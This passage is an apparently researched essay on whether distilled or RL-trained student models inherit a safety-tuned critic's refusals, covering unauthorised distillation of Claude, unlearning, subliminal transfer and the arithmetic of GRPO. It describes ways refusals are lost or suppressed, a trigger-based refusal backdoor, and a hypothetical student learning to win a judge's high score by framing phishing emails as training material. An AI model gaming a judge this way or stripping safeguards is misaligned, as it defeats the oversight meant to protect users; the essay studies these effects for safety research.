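# Does a model trained against a safety-tuned critic inherit the critic's constraints?

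## Students, critics and the signals that connect them

Developers of AI systems often use one model to train another. The model being trained is the *student*. The model that helps train it is the *critic*, which stays fixed while the student changes. A critic may supply answers for the student to copy, score the student's text, choose between two drafts, or correct an image. Many critics have had safety training that taught them to refuse some requests or avoid producing some content. A trained tendency of this kind is a *constraint*. The question is whether a student that learns from such a critic acquires its constraints.

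Suppose a company has a large chat model that refuses to explain how to break into a neighbor's wifi, and the company wants a small model that fits on a phone. The company has the large model answer a hundred thousand questions about chemistry, tax law and cooking, then trains the small model to reproduce those answers, a procedure called *distillation*. None of the questions involve wifi or anything else the large model would refuse. If a user then asks the small model how to break into a neighbor's wifi, it might refuse, because it picked up a tendency to refuse from the large model's answers on unrelated topics. It might comply, because its training included no refusals. It could also refuse this request but comply with a reworded one.

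Something like this already happens on a large scale, without the consent of the critic's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Most of the exchanges targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a source of rewards for training another model. Anthropic judged that the resulting models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but did not support this prediction with tests of the students. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) added that distilled models have in practice lacked proportionally robust safeguards. That statement is about released products,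 which may lack safeguards perhaps because the constraint never reached the student, or because later training weakened or removed it.

### Four signals

The simplest thing a critic can send is a written answer. A critic in this role is a *teacher*, and training consists of raising the probability that the student gives to each word the teacher wrote. In symbols, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

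$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's answer to it, and $D$ is the collection of such pairs. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The student is $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the teacher's next token. If that probability is 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss. If it is 0.01, the token adds 4.6. So the student changes most at the places where it gave the teacher's word little chance.

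This sum includes a refusal only if the teacher wrote one. The teacher wrote none in the phone example, so anything the student learns about refusing has to come from the teacher's answers about other subjects.

A student can be trained on a teacher's written answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each position. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared the two using a teacher deliberately made to refuse when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. The students picked up this refusal from the probabilities but barely, if at all, from the text. Qwen3-1.7B, a small student, refused 69.0% of triggered prompts after training on the probabilities and 3.0% after training on the written answers, compared with none before training. For Gemma-4B, the figures were 85.5% and 1.5%, compared with 1.5%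 before training. A planted trigger is an unusual constraint, and ordinary safety training may behave differently.

The second signal also uses the teacher's probabilities, but on text that the student wrote. This is *on-policy distillation*, "policy" being the term in reinforcement learning for the model that acts. The AI company Thinking Machines gives the motive in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*: a student that studies only the teacher's text learns what to do in situations the teacher gets into, and after one mistake that the teacher would never make, it is on unfamiliar ground. So the student writes an answer, the teacher reads it and returns the probability it would have given to each token, and the student moves away from tokens that the teacher finds much less likely than it did itself. The teacher writes nothing. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,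 summed over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RKL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ \sum_{v\in V} \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

$D$ supplies only prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means the student writes the answers. $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $v$ is a token in the vocabulary $V$. The inner sum is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token.

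The reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, which matters for refusals. Suppose the student answers a harmful request with "Sure" as its first word with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.001, while the teacher gives "Sure" 0.01 and "Sorry" 0.9. In the reverse divergence, "Sure" contributes 2.46 and "Sorry" only about −0.007, because the student hardly ever produces it. Training therefore pushes the student strongly away from "Sure" but barely towards "Sorry", and the probability may well go to some third opening. The forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability instead, so "Sorry" contributes 6.12 and the student has to raise its probability.

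Developers tend to pair the reverse divergence with the student's text and the forward divergence with the teacher's, but either divergence can be used with either text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried all four combinations. In one experiment, they told the teacher to reason in Spanish and counted how often the student did so. Three of the combinations transferred the Spanish almost completely. With the fourth, the reverse divergence on the student's text, the student mostly kept reasoning in English. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the teacher gives high probability to more English after an English sentence, whatever its instructions, so the student can keep the divergence low without switching to Spanish.

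A student may not learn to refuse from a teacher that would. A teacher that would have declined at the first word may still assign high probability to the fourth paragraph of a harmful answer, given the first three. In a Thinking Machines example, the teacher penalized the tokens that started an error in a puzzle solution but not the wrong final answer, which followed from the earlier text. But the teacher's signal on the first few words may be enough. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with a copy of itself that had a safety prompt, on 500 harmful examples. The disagreement between the two peaked within the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on how its answer begins, and at that point there is no earlier text in the answer to make compliance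 likely.

The third signal is a score. A critic that returns a score, or picks the better of two answers, is a *judge*, and training a student this way is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. The student now tries to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty for drifting. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from before this stage of training, $\mathrm{KL}$ is again the reverse divergence, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. When the judge only picks winners, developers often train a separate reward model on its picks and let that model supply $r$.

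A score gives the student little information, because it is one number for a whole answer, while the teacher in on-policy distillation returns one for every token. The penalty term also makes inheritance harder to study, because it keeps the student close to its behavior before training. If the student already refused harmful requests, the $\beta$ penalty pulls it back toward refusing even when the judge scores refusing and complying equally, and the surviving refusals may look like the judge's influence. The two formulas are closely related. Thinking Machines turned ordinary reinforcement-learning code into on-policy distillation by changing one line, which replaced the reference model with the teacher.

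Many laboratories do not use the raw score. They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) takes over from Shao and colleagues' earlier work. The student writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

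Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. (In reinforcement learning the word "critic" usually means a network that predicts future reward. GRPO does without that network, but it still needs a judge.)

If a judge scores four answers to a request for a phishing email 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. (Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, which gives advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16.) A far stricter judge that gave scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would produce exactly the same advantages. Even if all four answers are phishing emails that the judge rates as terrible, the student still learns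 to write more answers like the least terrible one. This is partly due to dividing by the standard deviation, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, inflates the advantages on prompts where the scores hardly vary.

If all four answers get the same score, however, every numerator is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt. (*OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A judge's constraint therefore reaches the student through differences in score between answers the student already produces, so the judge can't reward refusals if the student never refuses.

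Image generators can learn from a fourth kind of signal, a denoising direction. A diffusion model makes pictures by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit. To use a frozen diffusion model as a critic, a developer adds noise to a picture from the student and has the diffusion model estimate that noise, guided by a caption. The difference between the estimated noise and the added noise gives a direction in which to change the picture, and the developer updates the student's parameters accordingly. This method is called *score distillation*, though "score" here does not mean a judge's rating. The student can also be a 3D object, in which case each picture is a rendered view of the object.

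### Refusing and grading

A student might inherit two traits from a safety-tuned critic: what the critic declines to write and what it approves when grading. One can fairly easily occur without the other, so a model that won't write a phishing email won't necessarily mark one down.

The clearest case is in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), where a model trained only to be helpful readily gave harmful answers but could still criticize them and pick the less harmful of two. It had a usable sense of harm but little refusal to pass on. *HARC* (2026) adds some evidence from inside the models. It looked for the internal direction that tracks whether a request is harmful and the one that tracks whether the model refuses, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two diverged most in the late layers. *HARC* hypothesizes that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, whether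 or not the harmfulness direction is still active.

The four signals draw on these two traits differently. Written answers and token probabilities reflect what the critic would write, and a denoising direction similarly reflects what it would draw. A score reflects how the critic grades, which depends on the question it is asked. When DeepSeek had Claude grade against rubrics, the rubrics determined what counted. A judge asked only whether a program runs correctly will give full marks to working malware, if it agrees to grade it at all, even if it would have objected to writing it.

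So a student may receive both traits, only one, or neither. For example, the phone model might refuse the wifi question but give someone else's wifi-cracking tutorial the highest rating for clarity. A test that only sends harmful requests would not detect this, which matters most when the student later becomes a critic.

### Three comparisons

A student has *inherited* a constraint if it shows the constraint on inputs it was not trained on, and a matched student trained with an unconstrained critic does not. Testing on new inputs rules out memorized refusals, while the matched student rules out constraints that would have appeared even with an unconstrained critic. Studies omit the matched student more often than the new inputs, and instead compare the student with its teacher or with itself before training.

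Comparing a student only with its teacher can hide inheritance or falsely suggest it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly toward refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student trained on it did not over-refuse at all, and neither had the model it started from. The student and teacher therefore look unrelated in a direct comparison, but *SafeSteer* concludes that the student did acquire the teacher's safety features, without the excessive refusal. The opposite error is to credit the teacher whenever both models refuse. Most small chat models have had their own safety training and would refuse without the teacher's influence.

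Comparing a student before and after training shows whether the training did harm, but not whether the teacher caused it. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled small safety-tuned models from larger safety-tuned ones on a set of ordinary instructions, with a loss that gave equal weight to the set's own answers and to the teacher's probabilities. Gemma-2-2B complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test before distillation and 51.4% afterward. The same student fine-tuned on the same data with no teacher reached 53.2%, so the teacher had almost nothing to do with the increase. Without that second run, the increase could easily be reported as the teacher failing to pass on its constraint, or even damaging the student's.

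The Llama student gave a different result on another test, HarmBench. Its figure rose from 12.2% to 22.5% without a teacher and to 39.8% with one, so the teacher does seem to have made things worse there. I'm inclined not to rely on the 39.8%, because it depends heavily on formatting. It fell to 13.4% when the student's prompts kept the special chat markers and the teacher's did not.

Gains are as hard to attribute to distillation as losses are. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often match or beat the accuracy gains that people credit to distillation.

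Isolating the critic's effect on a student requires comparing that student with a second one whose critic lacks the constraint. Both students must start from the same model and train for the same length of time on the same prompts in the same format. In reinforcement learning, they must also share a reference model, or their penalty terms will differ.

The best example so far is Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*. They trained two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B, on 22 short scenarios, one toward accepting harm to people and the other toward avoiding it. Both versions and the original then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained students on the answers. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between its objective and people's safety.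 A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful choice in 58.7% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Neither student's training data contained anything about safety, so the 27.7-point gap must come from the teacher.

The apparent size of the effect depends on the comparison teacher, though. A harm-accepting teacher has been trained in the opposite direction, so it isn't an unconstrained baseline. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with on-policy distillation, the same student scored 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher, 28.4% with the harm-accepting one and 35.5% with the original. The harm-avoiding teacher's advantage is therefore 7.4 points over its harm-accepting twin but only 0.3 over the original. For a second student, Granite-4.1-8B, the two figures are 9.1 and 3.0. In both students, most of the gap between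 the twins comes from the harm-accepting teacher lowering the score.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether students inherit refusals. The three teachers complied with similar shares of the requests in HarmBench, between 4.5% and 5.5%, so there was almost no difference for the students to inherit. The students' compliance with harmful requests followed no consistent order by teacher, but this does not show that inheritance failed.

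König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher model's refusals by shifting its internal activations at five strengths. Each version of the teacher answered the same harmless prompts, and each set of answers trained one student. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher. The researchers then divided the student's increase in compliance with harmful requests, measured against the control, by the teacher's increase. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control. The ratio was therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, where 1 would mean that the student acquired the whole change. For Llama-2-7B, the ratio was 0.32 at the same setting and 0.25 at the next strongest. At the middle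 setting it was only 0.07, although the teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests.

These students inherited the absence of a constraint. They came from safety-tuned models and lost refusals that they already had. The ratio might not be the same for a student that starts without refusals and gains them from a strict teacher.

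## Three answers and the reasons given for each

There are three common answers to whether a student inherits its critic's constraints. The first is that the constraints carry over with the rest of the critic's behavior. The second is that they are lost during training. The third is that the student learns only what the training signal conveys, so the result depends on the prompts and on what the critic was asked to do. Researchers who distill models on purpose tend to be more hopeful than companies whose models others have copied without permission, but the two groups have quite different students in mind.

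### The constraint carries over

A student that imitates a teacher learns only from how the teacher behaves after safety training. The teacher's parameters may still hold instructions for breaking into wifi networks, but its answers rarely include them. The student should therefore learn the caution but not the suppressed material. It could end up safer than the teacher, because a little further training can undo the teacher's caution.

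Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. *Unlearning* means training a model to lose a chosen ability. They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew what was in each model's training data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its ability in Korean. They also taught a 300-million-parameter model all four arithmetic operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division.

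One of their unlearning methods trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary whenever it reads Korean, while predicting English as before. The model's average loss per token on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, about what random guessing would give, and its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. But when the researchers trained the model on Korean text again, it quickly regained the language.

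They then used the unlearned model as a teacher. The student had the same architecture but started from random parameters, and it learned to match the teacher's probabilities on both English and Korean text. The researchers then tried to restore the student's Korean by training it for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean text. They repeated this at ten learning rates and recorded the best relearning result at each point. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher. In some experiments, it was nearly as slow as a model that had never read the forbidden material.

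The arithmetic results were similar, though a worse teacher produced a student that resisted relearning less well. An unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activations left a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the even-spreading method. That teacher's student still resisted relearning better than the teacher did.

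Training a student from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to destroy. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is a copy of the teacher, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. More damage gave more resistance to relearning and took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

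The method did less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from Gemma-2-2B by shrinking every parameter by a quarter and then distilling. This slowed relearning in every configuration they tried, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. They suspect they trained too little, since the distillation text was only 0.015% of the size of Gemma's original training data.

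This is good evidence that a student can take on a teacher's limits and hold them more firmly than the teacher. It is weaker evidence about the phone model, because about half of the distillation text in the language experiment was Korean. The teacher's probabilities were nearly even on all of that Korean text, and the loss trained the student to match them. To do the equivalent, the phone company would have to include thousands of wifi questions along with the large model's refusals. The student in the language experiment also lacks an ability, whereas a model that refuses usually has the ability and doesn't use it.

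In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether distilling an aligned model would produce an aligned student. One of the researchers replied that the results weakly suggest it would, if "aligned" means behavior such as not saying harmful things and resisting jailbreaks, and that this behavior might even become more robust. The researcher suggested that a pretrained model learns many personas and later training selects one of them, so distillation might pass on only that persona. The researcher was less sure about hidden properties, such as whether a model is scheming, and worried that later reinforcement learning could introduce new problems.

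The persona idea suggests how a student model could learn a constraint from harmless data. If a cautious assistant answers chemistry questions in a recognizably cautious way, a student that learns to sound like that assistant may also learn to refuse like it.

An older result also supports this answer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. They tested these students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw abusive continuations. The more ChatGPT text a student had learned from, the less toxic its continuations were, and it learned to abstain in much the way ChatGPT did. The original LLaMA models had been trained only to predict text, so the students seem to have acquired a constraint they didn't start with.

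These students mostly picked up style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The students did not gain factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's conversations. If refusing is more like style than factual knowledge, it should be among the easier things to copy.

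I would not put much weight on the toxicity result alone. The training data came largely from conversations that ordinary users had shared online. The researchers removed duplicates and non-English text from the largest collection, but people often ask ChatGPT for things it declines, so the students had probably seen refusals. The toxicity score also measures abusive language, so clear, polite instructions for breaking into a neighbor's wifi would score well. Gudibande and colleagues did not train a student on the outputs of an equally polite teacher without safety training, so any polite text could have produced the improvement.

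### The constraint is lost

AI companies give the opposite answer when they talk about unauthorized copies. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 statement on the three Chinese laboratories that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an *Issue Brief* (2026) the same day, warning that a copy can program well yet inherit "little, if any," of the original's safety training.

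Neither claims that distillation always has this effect. Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and the Frontier Model Forum separates such authorized distillation from the adversarial kind. Their concern is with who chooses the prompts, because someone copying a model for its abilities chooses prompts that draw out those abilities. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at coding and the use of software tools, and Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Refusals don't help a developer build a better coding model, so the developer has good reason to remove any that turn up in the data.

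The economics make this more likely. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. A developer who selects answers this carefully will choose good solutions to difficult problems.

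Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was probably trying to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. So a distiller may well want its student to have constraints, but it will choose them itself, and Claude's ability to avoid a topic can help it train them into the student.

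A student may also lose constraints that it had before distillation. Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student did, even when it was trained on ordinary instructions with no teacher. A laboratory that trains a reasonably safe model on millions of Claude's coding answers could weaken the model's refusals in the same way, even if none of the answers were harmful.

Copies might also lack safeguards for a reason that has little to do with training. A company can protect a model by filtering requests and answers, monitoring use, and closing accounts. These protections aren't in the model's parameters, so a student doesn't acquire them by training on the model's answers. Anthropic's statement could therefore be true of a released copy even if the copy had inherited every refusal that Claude learned in training.

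The Frontier Model Forum, like Anthropic, reports no measurement of how students respond to harmful requests. Outsiders could easily test the models that the three laboratories have released, but only the laboratories could train the same models without Claude's answers for comparison.

The US government's main document on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), doesn't fill this gap. The September advisory, from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, accuses six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Its executive summary is about lost technology, shorter development times and money saved. The advisory gives no figures on the student models' safety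 and doesn't claim that they are unsafe. Its accusation that the companies evaded safeguards refers to how they got around restrictions on access.

One recommendation in the advisory does bear on inheritance. The agencies suggest that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less from copying them. This assumes that small changes in a teacher's answers will carry over to the student. If they do, a company could perhaps make an unauthorized student more cautious in the same way, although the agencies don't propose that.

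Anthropic has an obvious interest in the claim that copies are unsafe. It sells access to Claude and forbids customers to train competing systems on Claude's output without permission. Its statement also argues that the attacks strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. US officials are likely to care more about the national security problem of a copy without safeguards than about a breach of terms of service. The claim may still be true, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to want test results.

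Chinese officials have responded to the charge of copying but not to the question of safety. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to a US official cited by AsiaOne. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said in the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The dispute is about who may use the outputs of whose models, and it has produced very little evidence about what student models learn from those outputs.

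### The student gets only what the signal expresses

The third answer starts from the loss function. Suppose the phone company trains its small model on a set $B$ of harmless prompts, and let $h$ be the question about the neighbor's wifi, which is not in $B$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{x\in B} \ell_x(\theta)$$

where $\ell_x$ measures how far the student is from the teacher on prompt $x$. There is no term for $h$. Two students that behave identically on every prompt in $B$ have the same loss, even if one always refuses the wifi question and the other always answers it. The loss gives no reason to prefer either.

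The student's behavior on $h$ can still change, because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt. Let $s_h(\theta)$ be the student's log-odds of refusing $h$, which is the logarithm of its probability of refusing divided by its probability of complying. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta s_h \approx -\eta \sum_{x\in B} \nabla s_h(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell_x(\theta)$$

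The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is how much the quantity after the symbol changes when that parameter increases slightly. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the student kept separate parameters for every prompt, like a lookup table, every product would be zero and training on chemistry could not affect the wifi question. Neural networks share most of their parameters between prompts, so the products are usually not zero and may push the student toward refusing or away from it.

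A made-up example shows how either can happen. Suppose only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, affect whether a student refuses. Its log-odds of refusing are $a$ for a harmless prompt and $a+b$ for a harmful one. If $a=-3$ and $b=6$, it refuses 4.7% of harmless prompts and 95.3% of harmful ones. Now train it on a teacher that almost never refuses harmless questions, until the student refuses only 0.25% of them. This moves $a$ to about −6 and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the log-odds for harmful prompts fall to about 0 and the student refuses only about half of them.

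With an overcautious teacher that refuses 12% of harmless questions, $a$ would instead rise to about −2, and the student would refuse 98.2% of harmful prompts. Both cases use the same training prompts, none of which are harmful. A real model has billions of parameters and no such neat division, so one can't tell in advance from the loss whether refusals will increase or decrease. But Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student lost refusals after harmless training, as one would expect if some of the parameters behind refusing are also involved in ordinary helpfulness.

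The same calculation can isolate the teacher's contribution. Take two students that start out identical and train on the same harmless text, one with the probabilities of a constrained teacher $T$ and the other with those of an unconstrained teacher $U$. After one step with the forward divergence, the difference between their log-odds of refusing $h$ is approximately

$$s_h^{(T)} - s_h^{(U)} \approx \eta \sum_{x\in B}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \big[\pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t}) - \pi_U(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\ \nabla s_h(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

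As before, $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $t$ over the positions in the text. The term in square brackets is the difference between the two teachers on a harmless token. The product after it is how much the student's refusals change when training makes that token more likely. Inheritance through harmless data therefore requires the teachers to differ on harmless tokens whose parameters also affect refusing.

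If the two teachers assign the same probabilities throughout the harmless text, every bracket is zero, so the students are still identical after the first step. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the students remain exactly identical to the end of training, provided the two runs also share the same random choices, such as the order of the data. A safe teacher and an unsafe teacher that agree about chemistry therefore produce the same student, however each would have responded to the wifi question.

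In practice, safety training changes how a model writes about harmless things. The model may add warnings, soften a recommendation, or become slightly more likely to write "however" in a sentence about bleach. So the third answer comes in two versions. The weaker version requires only that the constraint leave some trace in the signal, and the calculation proves it. The stronger version requires the constraint to appear in a form that a person could find, such as a refusal or a warning. That depends on how real networks share parameters, which the calculation doesn't settle.

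Some of the results in the previous section count against the stronger version. The student models in Tang and Yen's study and in König and colleagues' study all learned from answers to harmless questions, yet how they dealt with harm depended on which teacher had written the answers. Defenders of the third answer can fall back on the weaker version, but no transfer experiment could count against that version, since any transfer would prove that a trace was present. The third answer is worth testing only if its defenders specify in advance what counts as expressing the constraint.

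Some evidence also supports this answer. Gudibande and colleagues trained some students on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, instead of the broad mix of conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions rose from 17 to 22 with this data but fell to 10 with the broad mix. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27 but fell to 15 with the broad mix. ChatGPT scored 31. The students gained factual accuracy when the data contained the right kind of question and lost it otherwise. However, refusing may spread more easily than facts do, because a single tendency to refuse can cover many requests, while learning who sang one song doesn't teach a model who sang another.

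A control experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the third answer more directly. They took the model that had read both English and Korean and trained it to match the probabilities of a model that had read only English. They trained a second student, which started from random parameters, to do the same. Both students came to match their teacher almost perfectly, on Korean as well as English. But when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the first student recovered the language quickly and the second did not, so the training signal had determined how both students behaved without removing the first one's hidden knowledge.

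This also limits the case that constraints carry over. A company that starts with an existing pretrained model, which was probably trained on text about wifi security, can at best train it not to discuss the subject. Lee and colleagues found resistance to relearning because they had first erased or badly damaged the student's parameters.

The argument about missing terms applies to the other signals too. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, but a developer still chooses the prompts, and harmless prompts will rarely lead the student to write anything the teacher was trained to avoid. In RLAIF, the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model are both averaged over the training prompts. If those prompts include no harmful requests, the penalty never measures drift on such requests, so it can protect the student's existing refusals only through shared parameters.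 In score distillation, the critic gives the image generator directions only for the captions that the developer supplies.

Adding harmful prompts to the training data helps, but they can't cover every dangerous request. If the teacher refuses 500 dangerous requests in English, the loss gains 500 terms, but none for the same requests in Zulu or for a request that a user splits into three innocent-looking questions. The student will probably still refuse many of these, because they closely resemble the training prompts and so the shared parameters should have a strong effect. The third answer therefore predicts that inheritance weakens as test prompts become less like the training prompts. The student will also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher answers a dangerous request because the user called it a scene in a novel, and that answer is in the data, the loss trains the student to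 answer too.

### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the training signal contains the constraint. The student models in Gudibande and colleagues' study were trained on thousands of ordinary conversations, probably including refusals, and became less toxic. MiniMax asked Claude mostly about code. Each result could be typical of its circumstances without contradicting the other. It is still uncertain how much of a teacher's constraint has to appear in its written answers before a student picks it up, and whether the constraint survives further training. Researchers could look for this outside a laboratory-made example by studying models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids some political subjects.

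The answers differ more sharply on whether a student model can inherit a constraint from data that doesn't visibly contain it. If it can, a company that trains a model on Claude's coding answers may unintentionally get some of Claude's caution, and filtering out refusals won't necessarily remove it. If it can't, the Frontier Model Forum's expectation is about right for a student that had no safety training of its own. The most direct evidence comes from work on *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

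The main arguments that constraints carry over are about students that imitate a teacher's answers, so judges are a separate problem. A judge gives the student only verdicts. Its tendency to refuse can pass to the student only if it also gives lower grades to answers it would refuse to write, even when asked to grade them on something else. A judge might also refuse to grade an answer, and the effect then depends on whether the developer's software counts the missing grade as zero or skips the answer.

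The last disagreement is about what happens when a student trains for a long time against a judge that overlooks some harmful answers. A student that trains on scores gains from finding those answers, while one that copies a teacher's written answers gains nothing from finding what the teacher would have overlooked. Suppose a judge gives phishing emails 1 out of 10, but gives 9 to those that claim to be examples for a staff training course. The student might write that claim in only one of its first fifty attempts, but that attempt gets by far the largest advantage in its group, and training makes the claim more common. The student should end up about as careful as the judge if constraints simply carry over, but it could end up much less careful if it gets only what the signal expresses, because the signal includes the judge's mistakes.

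## Training on a safe teacher's written answers

DeepSeek-R1 avoids many political subjects that American models discuss freely, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. If a model picks up its teacher's constraints by training on the teacher's written answers, these six models should avoid the same subjects.

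*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that for the most part they don't. The researchers collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censors. About 90% came from posts on Reddit and Twitter, and a language model wrote the rest. To separate political censorship from ordinary safety training, the researchers excluded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. R1 skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers on all 10,030 questions. It gave a stock reply favorable to China on 97.3% of them and declined to answer the other 2.7%.

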